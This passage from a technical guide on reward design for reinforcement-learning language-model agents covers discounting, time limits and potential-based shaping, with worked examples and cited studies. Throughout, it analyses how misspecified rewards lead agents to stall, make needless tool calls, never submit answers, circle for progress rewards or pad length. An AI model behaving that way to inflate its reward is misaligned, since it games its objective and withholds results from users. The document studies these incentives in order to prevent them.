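3. Divide the error in each state by L(s), and let L be the largest of these times. Each round then multiplies the largest of the divided errors by at most 1 − 1/L.

If the longest expected episode, L, is 20 steps, that factor is 0.95. L also limits the return. If no step earns more than some positive amount, no policy can earn more than L times that amount on average.

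Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, use this connection to rewrite a transient process as a discounted one. If K is an upper limit on the expected length, the new discount factor can be as low as 1 − 1/K. They divide the rewards in each state by a number based on the longest expected time remaining, and adjust the transition probabilities to match. The same actions are best in both versions, whereas adding a discount factor to the original rewards can change the best policy.

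James and Collins (2006), in *An analysis of transient Markov decision processes*, extend the finite-state results to much larger sets of states, including continuous ones, as long as the best return has an upper limit. They also give a condition that guarantees this limit and is always met when the states can be put in a numbered list. All possible texts can be listed this way, so the result is useful for agents whose state is everything written so far.

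Whether a process is transient doesn't depend on its rewards, so a designer can check this before choosing them. Kallenberg gives a procedure for tasks with finitely many states and actions and known probabilities. For each starting state, the designer calculates the highest probability under any policy that the episode is still running after one step, then after two, and so on. If this probability drops below 1 for every state, the process is transient. If it is still exactly 1 for some state after as many steps as there are states, the agent can keep the episode running forever from that state. Kallenberg also proves that if the episode is certain to end under every deterministic stationary policy, it is certain to end under every other policy, including those that depend on the agent's history.

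Without a time limit, the probability in the running example stays at 1 because the agent can always make another call. With the limit, it is 0 after turn 30, provided the state includes the current turn.

Nobody can list all the states of a language-model agent, but a designer can look for an ending that the agent can't prevent. This might be a limit on turns, a budget that every call reduces, or a customer who may hang up at any moment. Letting the agent submit an answer isn't enough, because it can choose not to.

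### A finite return does not mean a short episode

A transient process guarantees that the best return is finite and that standard methods can find it, but the policy they find may still prolong the episode as long as possible.

Recall the agent that has the right answer but earns 0.1 for each needless call, with a 5% chance each time that the customer hangs up. Delaying by one call raised its return. Bellman's equation shows what happens if it keeps going:

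V = max(1, 0.1 + 0.95V)

Its only solution is V = 2, and the best policy is never to submit. The agent makes 20 calls on average before the customer hangs up, and earns 0.1 for each. Value iteration from 0 gives 1, 1.05, 1.0975 and so on, with the gap to 2 shrinking by 5% a round. It converges to the correct value, but under the best policy the customer never gets an answer. Submitting would be better only if each call earned less than 0.05, which is the 5% chance of a hang-up multiplied by the reward of 1 that the agent would then lose.

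Dann and colleagues call a task of this kind a *stochastic longest path* problem if none of its rewards is negative, and a *stochastic shortest path* problem if none is positive. The name "longest path" is slightly misleading, since an agent may prefer a short route with large rewards to a long one with small rewards. But if every step earns the same positive reward, the best policy is the one with the longest expected episode. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, note that the end state can represent a goal when all the rewards are negative, and something undesirable when they are all positive.

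Longest path problems are also harder to learn in one respect. Dann and colleagues measure how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. If rewards are never positive, an agent that doesn't know in advance how large the total reward could get can do about as well as one that does. Dann and colleagues prove that when rewards are never negative, an agent without this knowledge unavoidably loses more. Intuitively, there might be a very long episode with a high total reward somewhere the agent hasn't explored, and it can't rule this out without losing a lot of reward.

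Researchers in the 1960s treated the two signs as separate models. Blackwell's *positive* model covers rewards of zero or more, and Strauch's *negative* model covers rewards of zero or less. In both, the total only moves in one direction, so it either settles or goes to infinity rather than swinging up and down forever. But the negative model is easier to work with in one respect. Its true values can't be above zero, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that Bellman's equation has only one solution in that range if some proper policy is optimal. The positive model has no such guarantee. In the loop between X and Y, all rewards are 0 or 1 and the best policy is proper, but every number from 1 upwards is still a solution.

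### Training with softmax policies and no discount

Language models usually learn by *policy gradient* methods, which don't need to solve Bellman's equation. These methods estimate how the expected return would change if each action became slightly more likely, then adjust the policy to raise that return. Most proofs that they work assume a discount factor γ below 1, but Lee and Ryu give proofs for γ = 1.

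The main assumption is that, under every policy and from every state, the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected total. An outcome reward automatically satisfies this because the agent receives it at most once.

Rewards for individual steps may violate the assumption, because it covers every policy, including one that repeats a rewarded call forever and so collects an infinite total. The reward of 0.1 per successful call in *SpeechGym* would violate it if episodes had no 50-step limit and there were no discounting. Small negative rewards also violate it if the agent can go on collecting them forever, even though they satisfy the conditions for stochastic shortest paths. The two theories therefore overlap, but only Lee and Ryu's can handle an outcome reward with zero-gain loops, and only Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's can handle a penalty per step with improper policies.

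When the assumption holds and no reward is negative, Lee and Ryu prove that natural policy gradient approaches the best possible return. After k updates, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/k. This is reassuring for outcome rewards of 0 or 1, but the proof covers only policies with a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. Neural networks aren't built this way, and they leave that case to later work.

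Negative rewards can leave a permanent gap between an agent's return and the best possible return. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or take an action that gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Its best policy is to stay forever, for a return of 0. But a *softmax* policy, the kind that language models use, turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero. It will eventually end the episode, so its return is −1 no matter how unlikely that action is on any one step.

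Long episodes can slow training even when every return is finite. For a simpler method, projected policy gradient, Lee and Ryu calculate the largest update that still guarantees convergence. If every policy is certain to end, this size shrinks roughly with the cube of the longest expected episode length, so going from 10 steps to 100 makes it about 900 times smaller. This is a worst-case figure, and real training may tolerate much larger updates.

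If an agent with a softmax policy can submit an answer in every state, it always has some chance of doing so. Every softmax policy is therefore proper in a task with finitely many states. This doesn't solve the problem of agents that never finish, because training can make that chance arbitrarily small. The chance is like u in the example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, except that here the reward per step doesn't shrink with it.

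Suppose each step earns c, after which the agent stops with probability p. Its return G is the reward for this step plus, if it doesn't stop, the same expected return again:

G = c + (1 − p)G, so G = c/p

With a reward of c = 0.1 per step, the expected return is 1 if the agent stops with probability 0.1 on each step, 10 if the probability is 0.01, and 100 if it is 0.001. No policy is best, as in the rewarding loop that Kallenberg describes. A reward for the right answer doesn't change this if the agent is certain to submit that answer eventually.

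Training therefore pushes p towards zero, and the push gets stronger as p falls. In a softmax with two options, stopping and continuing, the gradient of the return with respect to the score for stopping is −c(1 − p)/p. With c = 0.1, this is −0.1 when p is 0.5, −0.9 when p is 0.1, and −9.9 when p is 0.01. Softmax gradients usually fade as a probability approaches zero, because changing the score hardly changes the probability. Here the fading is outweighed because episodes get longer as p falls, so each small change in p has a larger effect on the return. If training followed the gradient exactly, p would fall at a nearly constant rate and reach zero after a finite amount of training. Real updates are noisy and limited in size, and a time limit caps the return, so an actual agent's p would approach zero less smoothly.

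## Choose the discount factor and the time limit

A discount factor below 1 and a time limit both keep the return finite, but an agent may still get a higher return by taking longer. A designer can calculate how strong the discount must be to prevent this, but a discount that strong may also lead the agent to avoid tasks that need many steps.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does. The first reward is certain, the second arrives with probability γ, and the third with probability γ². The expected total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted return.

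With γ = 0.95, this works like the earlier example of a customer who has a 5% chance of hanging up after each needless call. In general, the imaginary episode lasts at most 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so every policy is proper (certain to reach an end). If no step earns more than some positive amount r, the return can't exceed r/(1 − γ). For an agent that earns 0.1 per call, this limit is 2, as before.

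If real episodes break off at random, their typical length suggests a value for γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process that takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. If customers hang up after one turn in 100, γ would be 0.99. Both values assume that the chance of stopping is the same at every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a single γ may be inaccurate when endings depend on the state or the agent's actions. For example, customers might hang up more often when the agent wastes their time.

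### Calculate the break-even step reward

Discounting shrinks later rewards, but an extra positive reward still adds something. An agent that earns c on each of T steps has a return of

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

which rises with T. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, it is 0.45 after 5 steps and 1.57 after 30, and it approaches 2.

Waiting has a cost only because the reward for finishing shrinks too. An agent that already has the right answer can submit it now for B, or make one more call first for c + γB. The extra call pays if and only if

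c > (1 − γ)B

So the break-even step reward is (1 − γ)B. With γ = 0.95 and B = 1, it is 0.05. The running example gives 0.1 per call, so the agent still gets a higher return by delaying. With γ = 1, the break-even value is zero, so any positive step reward makes delaying increase the return.

Making k more calls before submitting changes the return by (1 − γ^k) × (c/(1 − γ) − B). The first factor is positive and grows with k, so if one useless call raises the return, more calls raise it further. The agent therefore gets the highest return either by submitting immediately or by waiting as long as it can.

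The table applies this to the running example, where the agent has the right answer after turn 5 and the limit is 30 turns.

| γ | Break-even reward per call | Submits on turn 6 | Submits on turn 30 | Never submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The designer can make answering promptly the best choice by setting γ below 0.9 or using a smaller reward per call. Raising B also works with discounting, although it didn't without it. With γ = 0.95, any B above 2 is enough.

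A discount factor close to 1 does little to stop step rewards from making longer episodes more valuable. Fan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, for which the break-even step reward is 0.01. They gave 0.1 for a successful call, ten times as much.

Levina, Pappas and colleagues derived the same condition in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) for an agent that moves around a grid. The agent earns r for each move towards a target and R for reaching one. With targets in two opposite corners, every move brings it closer to one of them, so it can go back and forth and earn r every time. They show that the shortest route is best if r < R(1 − γ), which means r < 0.1 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

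With only one target, moving away earns nothing and moving back earns r. A two-step detour therefore earns γr and delays R by two steps, which reduces R's discounted value by (1 − γ²)R. The condition becomes r < R(1 − γ²)/γ, and the threshold rises to 0.21. We can check any loop the same way, by comparing its total discounted reward with the loss from delaying everything that follows.

In their experiments, Levina and colleagues set r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, which meets the stricter condition for any γ below 0.9999. The agent found the shortest paths, except with a hierarchical method that chose the nearest target at each stage.

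### Discount the reward for success

If the only reward is for success, discounting makes earlier success more valuable. A success on step T is worth γ^(T−1) times the success reward B, and a failure is worth nothing. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that discounting matters only if episodes can end early. If every episode has the same length, it shrinks every success equally and doesn't change which policy is best.

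The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and that researchers have hardly explored using lower values to control length. The few experiments have had mixed results.

*GEM* (2025) reports that discounting worked on a simple task, in which a small language model guessed a number from 1 to 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model took fewer turns, approaching the 5.6 given for binary search (halving the range with each guess). Discounting suits this task because a slower strategy has no advantage.

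Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. For γ close to 1, the expected return is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. When γ is close enough to 1, p matters most, and L only decides between policies that succeed equally often. They prove that for any finite set of policies, some γ below 1 is close enough. With a lower γ, the agent may prefer a policy that is shorter but succeeds less often.

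Their models wrote shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters cut its average answer from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91%. Phi-4 shortened its answers by about a third or more on four harder problem sets. Its accuracy rose on three of them and fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on the fourth.

These results show that discounting can be harmless in such tasks, but γ needs to be chosen carefully. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the shortest answers while matching undiscounted training accuracy. They suggest finding this value by bisection, lowering γ from 1 until accuracy starts to fall. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of γ sometimes reduced accuracy. Discounting every token, instead of only the reasoning, also reduced accuracy on GSM8K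 by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The right γ also depends on what counts as a step. A success after 500 tokens keeps 61% of its value with γ = 0.999 per token, but almost none with γ = 0.95. If a step is a whole turn, γ = 0.95 discounts the success much less.

An agent may also respond by making each step bigger. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle and let it choose how long each action lasted. They note that a discounted final reward encourages longer actions because the discount applies per action, not per second. They welcomed this because longer actions helped the agent explore. A designer who wants to save time or computing power might not want longer steps, since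 a language model could take fewer turns by writing more in each one.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that answers questions by searching the web, applies the discount to each step. If an attempt takes T steps and earns an outcome reward r, step i receives

r × γ^(T−i)

The last step receives the full reward and earlier steps receive less. With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step of a correct attempt would receive 0.63r if the attempt took 10 steps and 0.32r if it took 23, the agent's average. This is meant to encourage shorter searches. Moonshot AI didn't publish the value of γ or a comparison with undiscounted training, so it's hard to tell how much the discount helped.

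GRPO normally gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, so it doesn't naturally support a different discounted reward for each turn. *GEM* therefore uses another training method. Ayoub and colleagues use GRPO but discount the reward for the whole attempt.

### Check what the discount does to long tasks

A discount treats useful and wasted steps alike. Suppose an agent has an answer with an 80% chance of being right and could spend ten more turns checking it. With γ = 0.95 and no step rewards, submitting now is worth 0.8. Checking first would be worth only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, even if it made success certain. If checking raised the chance of success to 90%, it would be worthwhile only with γ above about 0.988.

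*Delayed Geometric Discounts* (2022) illustrates the same problem with a corridor of 2,000 states that has a reward of 1 at one end, a reward of 0.9 at the other and a penalty in the middle. With a low γ, the agent heads for whichever reward is nearer, so it reaches the better one from only about half the starting positions.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about language-model agents. They trained models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where a typical request might be to move one alarm and switch off the others. Automatic checks decide whether the agent has succeeded. Their training method, also called ProCredit, reruns these checks after every turn and gives a reward of half the change in the fraction passed. Success at the end earns a reward of 1. Each turn's credit depends partly on the rewards from that turn onwards, for which they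 tried discount factors of γ = 1 and γ = 0.95.

They prove that inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the return from every earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. This is because every reward after the insertion arrives one turn later and is multiplied by γ once more, while rewards before it don't change. With γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the return by 5% of the value still to come. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". It is the (1 − γ)B term from the break-even formula, with the discounted value of all the later rewards in place of B.

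One of their examples compares two successful attempts at a task with three checks. The shorter attempt passes the checks on turns 2, 5 and 8, and the longer one on turns 4, 10 and 16. Without discounting, the return from the first turn is 1.5 for both. With γ = 0.95, it is 1.11 for the shorter attempt and 0.79 for the longer one.

The same thing happened in training. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest one received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups with γ = 0.95. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 reduced this to between 5% and 16%.

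Training with the discount made the agents faster but less successful. The table shows the results for 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models on tasks that Ma and colleagues sorted by how often an agent trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded.

| Model and γ | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, γ = 1 | 18.4 turns, 93.3% success | 23.9 turns, 73.8% | 33.7 turns, 20.2% |
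| 4B, γ = 0.95 | 15.5 turns, 92.6% | 20.2 turns, 69.0% | 29.3 turns, 17.9% |
| 9B, γ = 1 | 16.4 turns, 95.2% | 21.5 turns, 78.7% | 31.2 turns, 19.4% |
| 9B, γ = 0.95 | 14.0 turns, 88.6% | 18.0 turns, 64.8% | 24.1 turns, 9.8% |

Across all tasks in this test, removing the discount raised the success rate from 68.5% to 71.5% for the 4B model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the 9B model and from 65.1% to 78.7% for a 35B model. Ma and colleagues conclude that medium and hard tasks need their extra turns, while easy tasks can do without them. The 4B results fit this conclusion well, but with the 9B model the discount also lowered success on easy tasks by almost 7 percentage points.

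They also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. This made no clear difference to the 4B model, but the 9B and 35B models scored 4 to 5 points lower than without discounting. Preferring the shorter of several successful attempts therefore seems to lower scores by itself. A different method, GiGPO, also did better without discounting on the two larger models.

The evidence that γ = 0.95 hurt the larger models is fairly strong, even though each result is an average of only three training runs. The explanation is less certain. ProCredit also compares whole attempts by their undiscounted scores, so with γ = 0.95 the two parts of its training signal are based on different objectives. This mismatch might have made training worse in other ways, and the shorter attempts might be a side effect.

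This is consistent with the mathematics results, because Ayoub and colleagues adjusted γ until it did no harm. For a task that needs 34 turns, γ = 0.95 reduces the value of success at the first turn to 18%. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which also discounts rewards by turn, calls the right choice of γ crucial. A designer can at least calculate γ^(T−1) for the longest task the agent should still attempt. If the result is small, the agent has little incentive to learn that task.

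### Watch for delayed penalties

Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so an agent that expects to fail can increase its discounted return by stalling. With γ = 0.95, delaying a final penalty of 1 by 20 steps shrinks it to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. This is equivalent to a 64% chance that the episode stops at random before the penalty arrives. But if real episodes don't stop at random, stalling only delays the failure.

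In this case, B is −1 in the break-even formula, so an extra step increases the discounted return whenever c > −0.05. The agent will therefore accept a small penalty on every step to postpone a large one. With a step penalty of 0.03, failing immediately earns −1, while stalling for 20 steps and then failing earns −0.74.

This effect can make training smoother. The agent in the earlier example can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or end the episode with a reward of −1. Without discounting, its return jumps from −1 to 0 when its chance of ending the episode reaches exactly zero. Lee and Ryu point out that discounting removes such jumps. With γ = 0.95 and a 0.1% chance of ending on each step, the return is about −0.02 instead of −1, entirely because the penalty is postponed.

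The simplest fix is to give 0 for failure and a positive reward for success, so the agent has no final penalty to postpone. The designer can also discount only successes, as Moonshot AI does, or give each step a penalty larger than 1 − γ times the final penalty.

Some training methods encourage stalling even with γ = 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect in PPO, a common policy gradient method. PPO has a second decay factor, λ, which controls how far back the credit for a final reward spreads. With λ below 1, the last few tokens receive most of the credit or blame. Because PPO averages its training loss over all the tokens, a longer response dilutes the blame for a wrong answer and the credit for a right one, so training favors longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

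To test this, they trained a model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the training loss fell. The return was the same at every length, so it can't explain the growth. A designer who sees responses getting longer should therefore check the training method as well as the reward.

### Set the time limit and decide what happens there

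With a time limit of H steps, the return can't exceed H times the largest step reward, even with γ = 1. In the running example, calls can add at most 30 × 0.1 = 3. The limit caps the gain from delay but doesn't remove the incentive to delay. If every extra step adds reward, the best policy uses all the steps available, so raising H from 30 to 60 raises the best return from 3.9 to 6.9 and adds 30 useless calls.

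A lower limit saves steps, and *GEM* notes that researchers using GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns to make agents more efficient. But the same limit applies to easy and hard tasks. In the AppWorld experiments, a limit of 25 turns would probably have cut off few attempts at easy tasks but many at hard ones, which took over 30 turns on average without discounting.

An agent's memory can also limit how long an episode lasts. Moonshot AI found that an agent that kept everything it read could fill its memory within 10 rounds of searching. Letting it discard unneeded documents extended some attempts beyond 50 rounds. A model trained this way used 30% more rounds and performed better.

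The designer must also decide whether training should treat the cut-off as an end or include the estimated value of what would have followed. Pardo and colleagues named the second approach *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They compared the two approaches in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as an end and received the time as an input went to the closest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put. An agent that estimated the value beyond the cut-off learned to head for the most rewarding goal, however far away it was. The first behaviour is right if the task really ends at the cut-off, and the second is right if it continues. A third agent, which treated the cut-off as an end but didn't receive the time, headed for the closest goal even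 when it couldn't get there before the episode stopped.

The same difference appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When the cut-off counted as an end and the agent could see the time, it threw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained a little distance but left it about to fall. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

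If the task would continue past the time limit, training should estimate the value beyond the cut-off. But the time limit then no longer caps the return that the agent learns to maximize. In the running example with γ = 0.95, the estimated return from never submitting would be 2 instead of 1.57, as if the agent could collect rewards forever. With γ = 1, the estimate would grow without bound. The designer should therefore check the step reward as if there were no time limit.

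For most language-model agents, running out of turns is a failure, so the cut-off should count as the end of the episode, and the agent should be able to see how many turns remain. Methods that add up the rewards from a complete episode, such as GRPO, already treat the cut-off as the end.

An agent that doesn't know the answer does better to stall if the penalty for running out of turns is smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer. With γ = 1, making the two penalties equal removes the advantage of stalling. But with γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 on turn 30 is discounted to 0.23 at the first turn, so the agent still does better to stall.

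## Pay for changes in progress

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the agent earns 0.01 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal, and it rides in a circle 40 metres across. On each lap it gets 40 metres closer and earns 0.4, then gets 40 metres further away and loses nothing, so the loop gain is 0.4 per lap. If it also lost 0.01 for every metre it moved away, the loop gain would be zero and it would have no reason to circle.

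### Reward the change in a potential

The same fix works for any measure of progress. A *potential*, Φ, is a number attached to each state, such as the fraction of a task's subgoals the agent has achieved, or minus its distance from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add the following term to every step reward without changing which policies are best:

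F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is called *potential-based shaping*. To see why it works, let s₀ be the start state and s₁, s₂ and so on the states that follow. The first two steps add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, so an episode of T steps adds

γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, this is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gets the same addition however long its episodes are, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Partway through an episode, shaping likewise lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

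In the running example, we could drop the reward of 0.1 per call and set Φ to 0.5 once the agent has found the answer, and to 0 before that and after the episode ends. With γ = 1, the agent earns 0.5 for finding the answer on turn 5. Submitting it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the return is 1 whether the agent submits on turn 6 or turn 30. If it never submits, it loses the 0.5 at the time limit and ends with 0. With γ = 0.95, the return is 0.77 for submitting on turn 6, 0.23 for turn 30 and 0 for never submitting. The outcome reward alone would give the same returns, but shaping also rewards the agent on turn 5, when it finds the answer.

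Ng and colleagues also prove that any other addition to the reward might make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions.

A bad potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms with a potential learned from a model's judgements of which of two images showed more progress. In one test, they used correct judgements instead and reversed a chosen share of them. The arm learned to open a door even when every judgement was reversed. A method that used the learned score directly as a reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks. Every episode had a fixed number of steps, so the experiments are evidence that shaping tolerates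 errors, but they don't test whether it controls episode length.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests whether trained models keep the best behavior. The agent chooses which tools to use, with a penalty for each one, and then guesses a hidden label. The task is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Models trained on the outcome reward, or on a potential-based version with intermediate rewards, behaved most like the best policy, while models rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call behaved most like a policy that plans only one step ahead.

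Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each action received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). As this credit increased, the reward stopped favoring any wrong actions in their test cases between 0.90 and 0.95, and the trained models' choices shifted in the same direction. Rewarding changes in progress may therefore not be enough if training credits each action only with its immediate reward.

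### Set the potential to zero at the end

Müller and Kudenko cite a 2017 result by Grześ that, if episodes are finite, the potential must be zero in every end state. Otherwise, the return includes the extra term γ^TΦ(s_T), which depends on how and when the episode ends.

With γ = 1, the extra term is the final potential. Suppose Φ is the fraction of ten relevant documents that the agent has found, a correct answer earns 1, and the agent needs only five of the documents to answer correctly. If the agent keeps the final potential, it earns 1.5 by answering after five documents and 2 by finding the other five first. The extra searches are padding, but they can add at most 0.5.

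With γ below 1, the extra term also depends on the length of the episode. At γ = 0.95, a final potential of 0.5 adds 0.37 to an episode of 6 steps and 0.11 to one of 30, so the agent has a reason to end early, even with a wrong answer. If the final potential is −0.5, delaying the end from step 6 to step 30 raises the return by 0.26.

The rule also applies to time limits if training treats the cut-off as the end of the episode. If training instead estimates the value of what would have followed the cut-off, the last state should keep its ordinary potential, because the shaped value of that state is lower by Φ, which cancels the potential.

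When the final potential is zero, the agent loses Φ on its last step, so finishing can look unattractive to an agent that hasn't learned much yet. Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1, so the total reward for reaching it stays positive.

Shaping also provides no training signal when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, if training compares only total rewards. With γ = 1 and an outcome reward of 0 for failure, every failed attempt from the same start has the same return, −Φ(s₀). Shaping helps such a group only if training gives separate credit to individual steps. Some rewards for language-model agents keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, which makes partial progress part of the goal.

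### Use the same discount factor in both places

The potentials cancel only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the return. If the two differ, the agent gains or loses reward on every step, depending on its current potential.

| Shaping term | Return | Effect of spending one more step at potential Φ |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Discounted by γ | None |
| Φ(next) − Φ(current) | Undiscounted | None |
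| Φ(next) − Φ(current) | Discounted by γ | Adds (1 − γ)Φ |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Undiscounted | Subtracts (1 − γ)Φ |

A designer who uses plain differences in a discounted return, as in the third row, rewards the agent for gaining progress and losing it later. With γ = 0.95, suppose the agent gains 0.5 now and loses it ten steps later. The loss shrinks to 0.95¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.30, so the agent is about 0.20 ahead with nothing to show for it. We can see where this comes from by splitting the difference in two:

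Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in brackets is correct shaping. The rest is a step reward for progress already made, equal to 0.025 per step when the potential is 0.5.

Whether this makes delay worthwhile depends on the reward the agent can get by finishing. The break-even step reward is (1 − γ)B, so an agent gains by waiting only if Φ is greater than B. With Φ = 0.5 and B = 1, an agent that has the right answer still does best to submit it immediately. But an agent that can only fail has B = 0, so it gains by stalling to postpone the loss of its 0.5, just as it would gain by postponing any other final penalty.

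Waiting has no net effect on the total from correct shaping, though the step rewards can look like a penalty on length. An agent that stays at a potential of 0.5 gets −0.025 on every step, since 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025. But each step also postpones the loss of 0.5 at the end, and that delay is worth 0.025, which cancels the penalty.

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make with language models, because the standard shaping formula contains a γ but their training often doesn't discount. If the final potential is zero, the total shaping reward is then

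−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))]

A positive potential now penalizes every step, and a negative one rewards it. If the shaping term has γ = 0.95 and the potential is 0.5, making 24 useless calls before submitting lowers the total reward by 0.6. At a potential of −0.5, the same calls raise it by 0.6.

The penalty also grows as the agent makes progress. At an average potential of 0.5, the total penalty exceeds the reward of 1 for success if the task takes more than about 40 steps. The agent would then do better by making no progress.

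Negative potentials are a natural choice when progress means getting closer to something. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how much more text a language model will write, on a scale from −1 (a very long continuation) to 0 (finished). Zhang and colleagues suggest using this prediction as a potential. They say this is safe if the same γ is used, the potential stays fixed and its value is zero at the end. They haven't yet used it in reinforcement learning.

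This potential shows how badly a mismatch can go wrong. With n tokens left to write, its value is −(1 − γⁿ). If the predictions are right, the shaping reward for the next token is

(1 − γⁿ) − γ(1 − γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γ

So every token gets the same positive reward. This does no harm in a return with the same discount factor, because the total depends only on the prediction at the start. In an undiscounted return, it is a constant positive step reward, so a designer who meant to reward progress towards the end of the answer would be rewarding longer answers. With γ = 0.999 in the shaping term, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets a total of 1 and an answer of 2,000 tokens gets 2.

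### Score each state only once

The potentials also cancel only if the number added when the agent enters a state equals the number subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a language model scores progress and gives the same unchanged work 0.52 on arrival and 0.50 on departure. The agent gains 0.02 on every step without doing anything, or 0.6 over 30 steps. Random errors would tend to average out, but a consistent gap would reward longer episodes.

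Researchers appear to disagree about whether the potential should change during training. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the potential before training the policy, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply when both change together. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential throughout training, citing a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the best policies stay the same even if the potential changes over time.

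I think this is mostly solved, because the sum telescopes as long as the step into a state and the step out of it use the same score for that state, even if the score changes in a later episode. Each time Müller and Kudenko retrain the potential, they recalculate the rewards for all their stored steps, so every step uses the same version. A designer who scores states with a language model can save each score and reuse it. Freezing the potential is still simpler, and it gives the agent a steadier signal to learn from.

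### Compare changes in progress with a running total

A designer might reward the current level of progress on every step instead of rewarding changes in it. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in theory and in training.

Chen and colleagues study agents that answer questions about a series of images but see only one at a time. The agents must save notes about each image and search them later. The researchers divide each task into subgoals, such as reading a word, saving it and finding the note again. An automatic checker verifies a subgoal only if the evidence is sound and the agent has completed every earlier subgoal that this one depends on. The potential is the fraction of subgoals verified, with partial credit when a search finds only some of the notes needed.

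The reward for each step is the change in potential, minus 1/N for an error, where N is the number of subgoals. Rewards are not discounted and the potential starts at zero, so the return is the final potential minus the total error penalty.

This reward keeps the final potential, so progress is the objective itself, not an addition to another reward. Giving the right answer is one of the subgoals, and the return reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent completes all of them without an error. But the reward may discourage the agent from answering when it's unsure. If all N subgoals have equal weight, a right answer adds 1/N and a wrong one subtracts 1/N, so answering raises the expected return only if the agent is more than 50% likely to be right.

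Chen and colleagues first prove that rewarding changes in progress is the only way to make every loop worth exactly zero. Let F(x, y) be the reward for going from progress x to progress y, and let h(x) be the reward for going from 0 to x.

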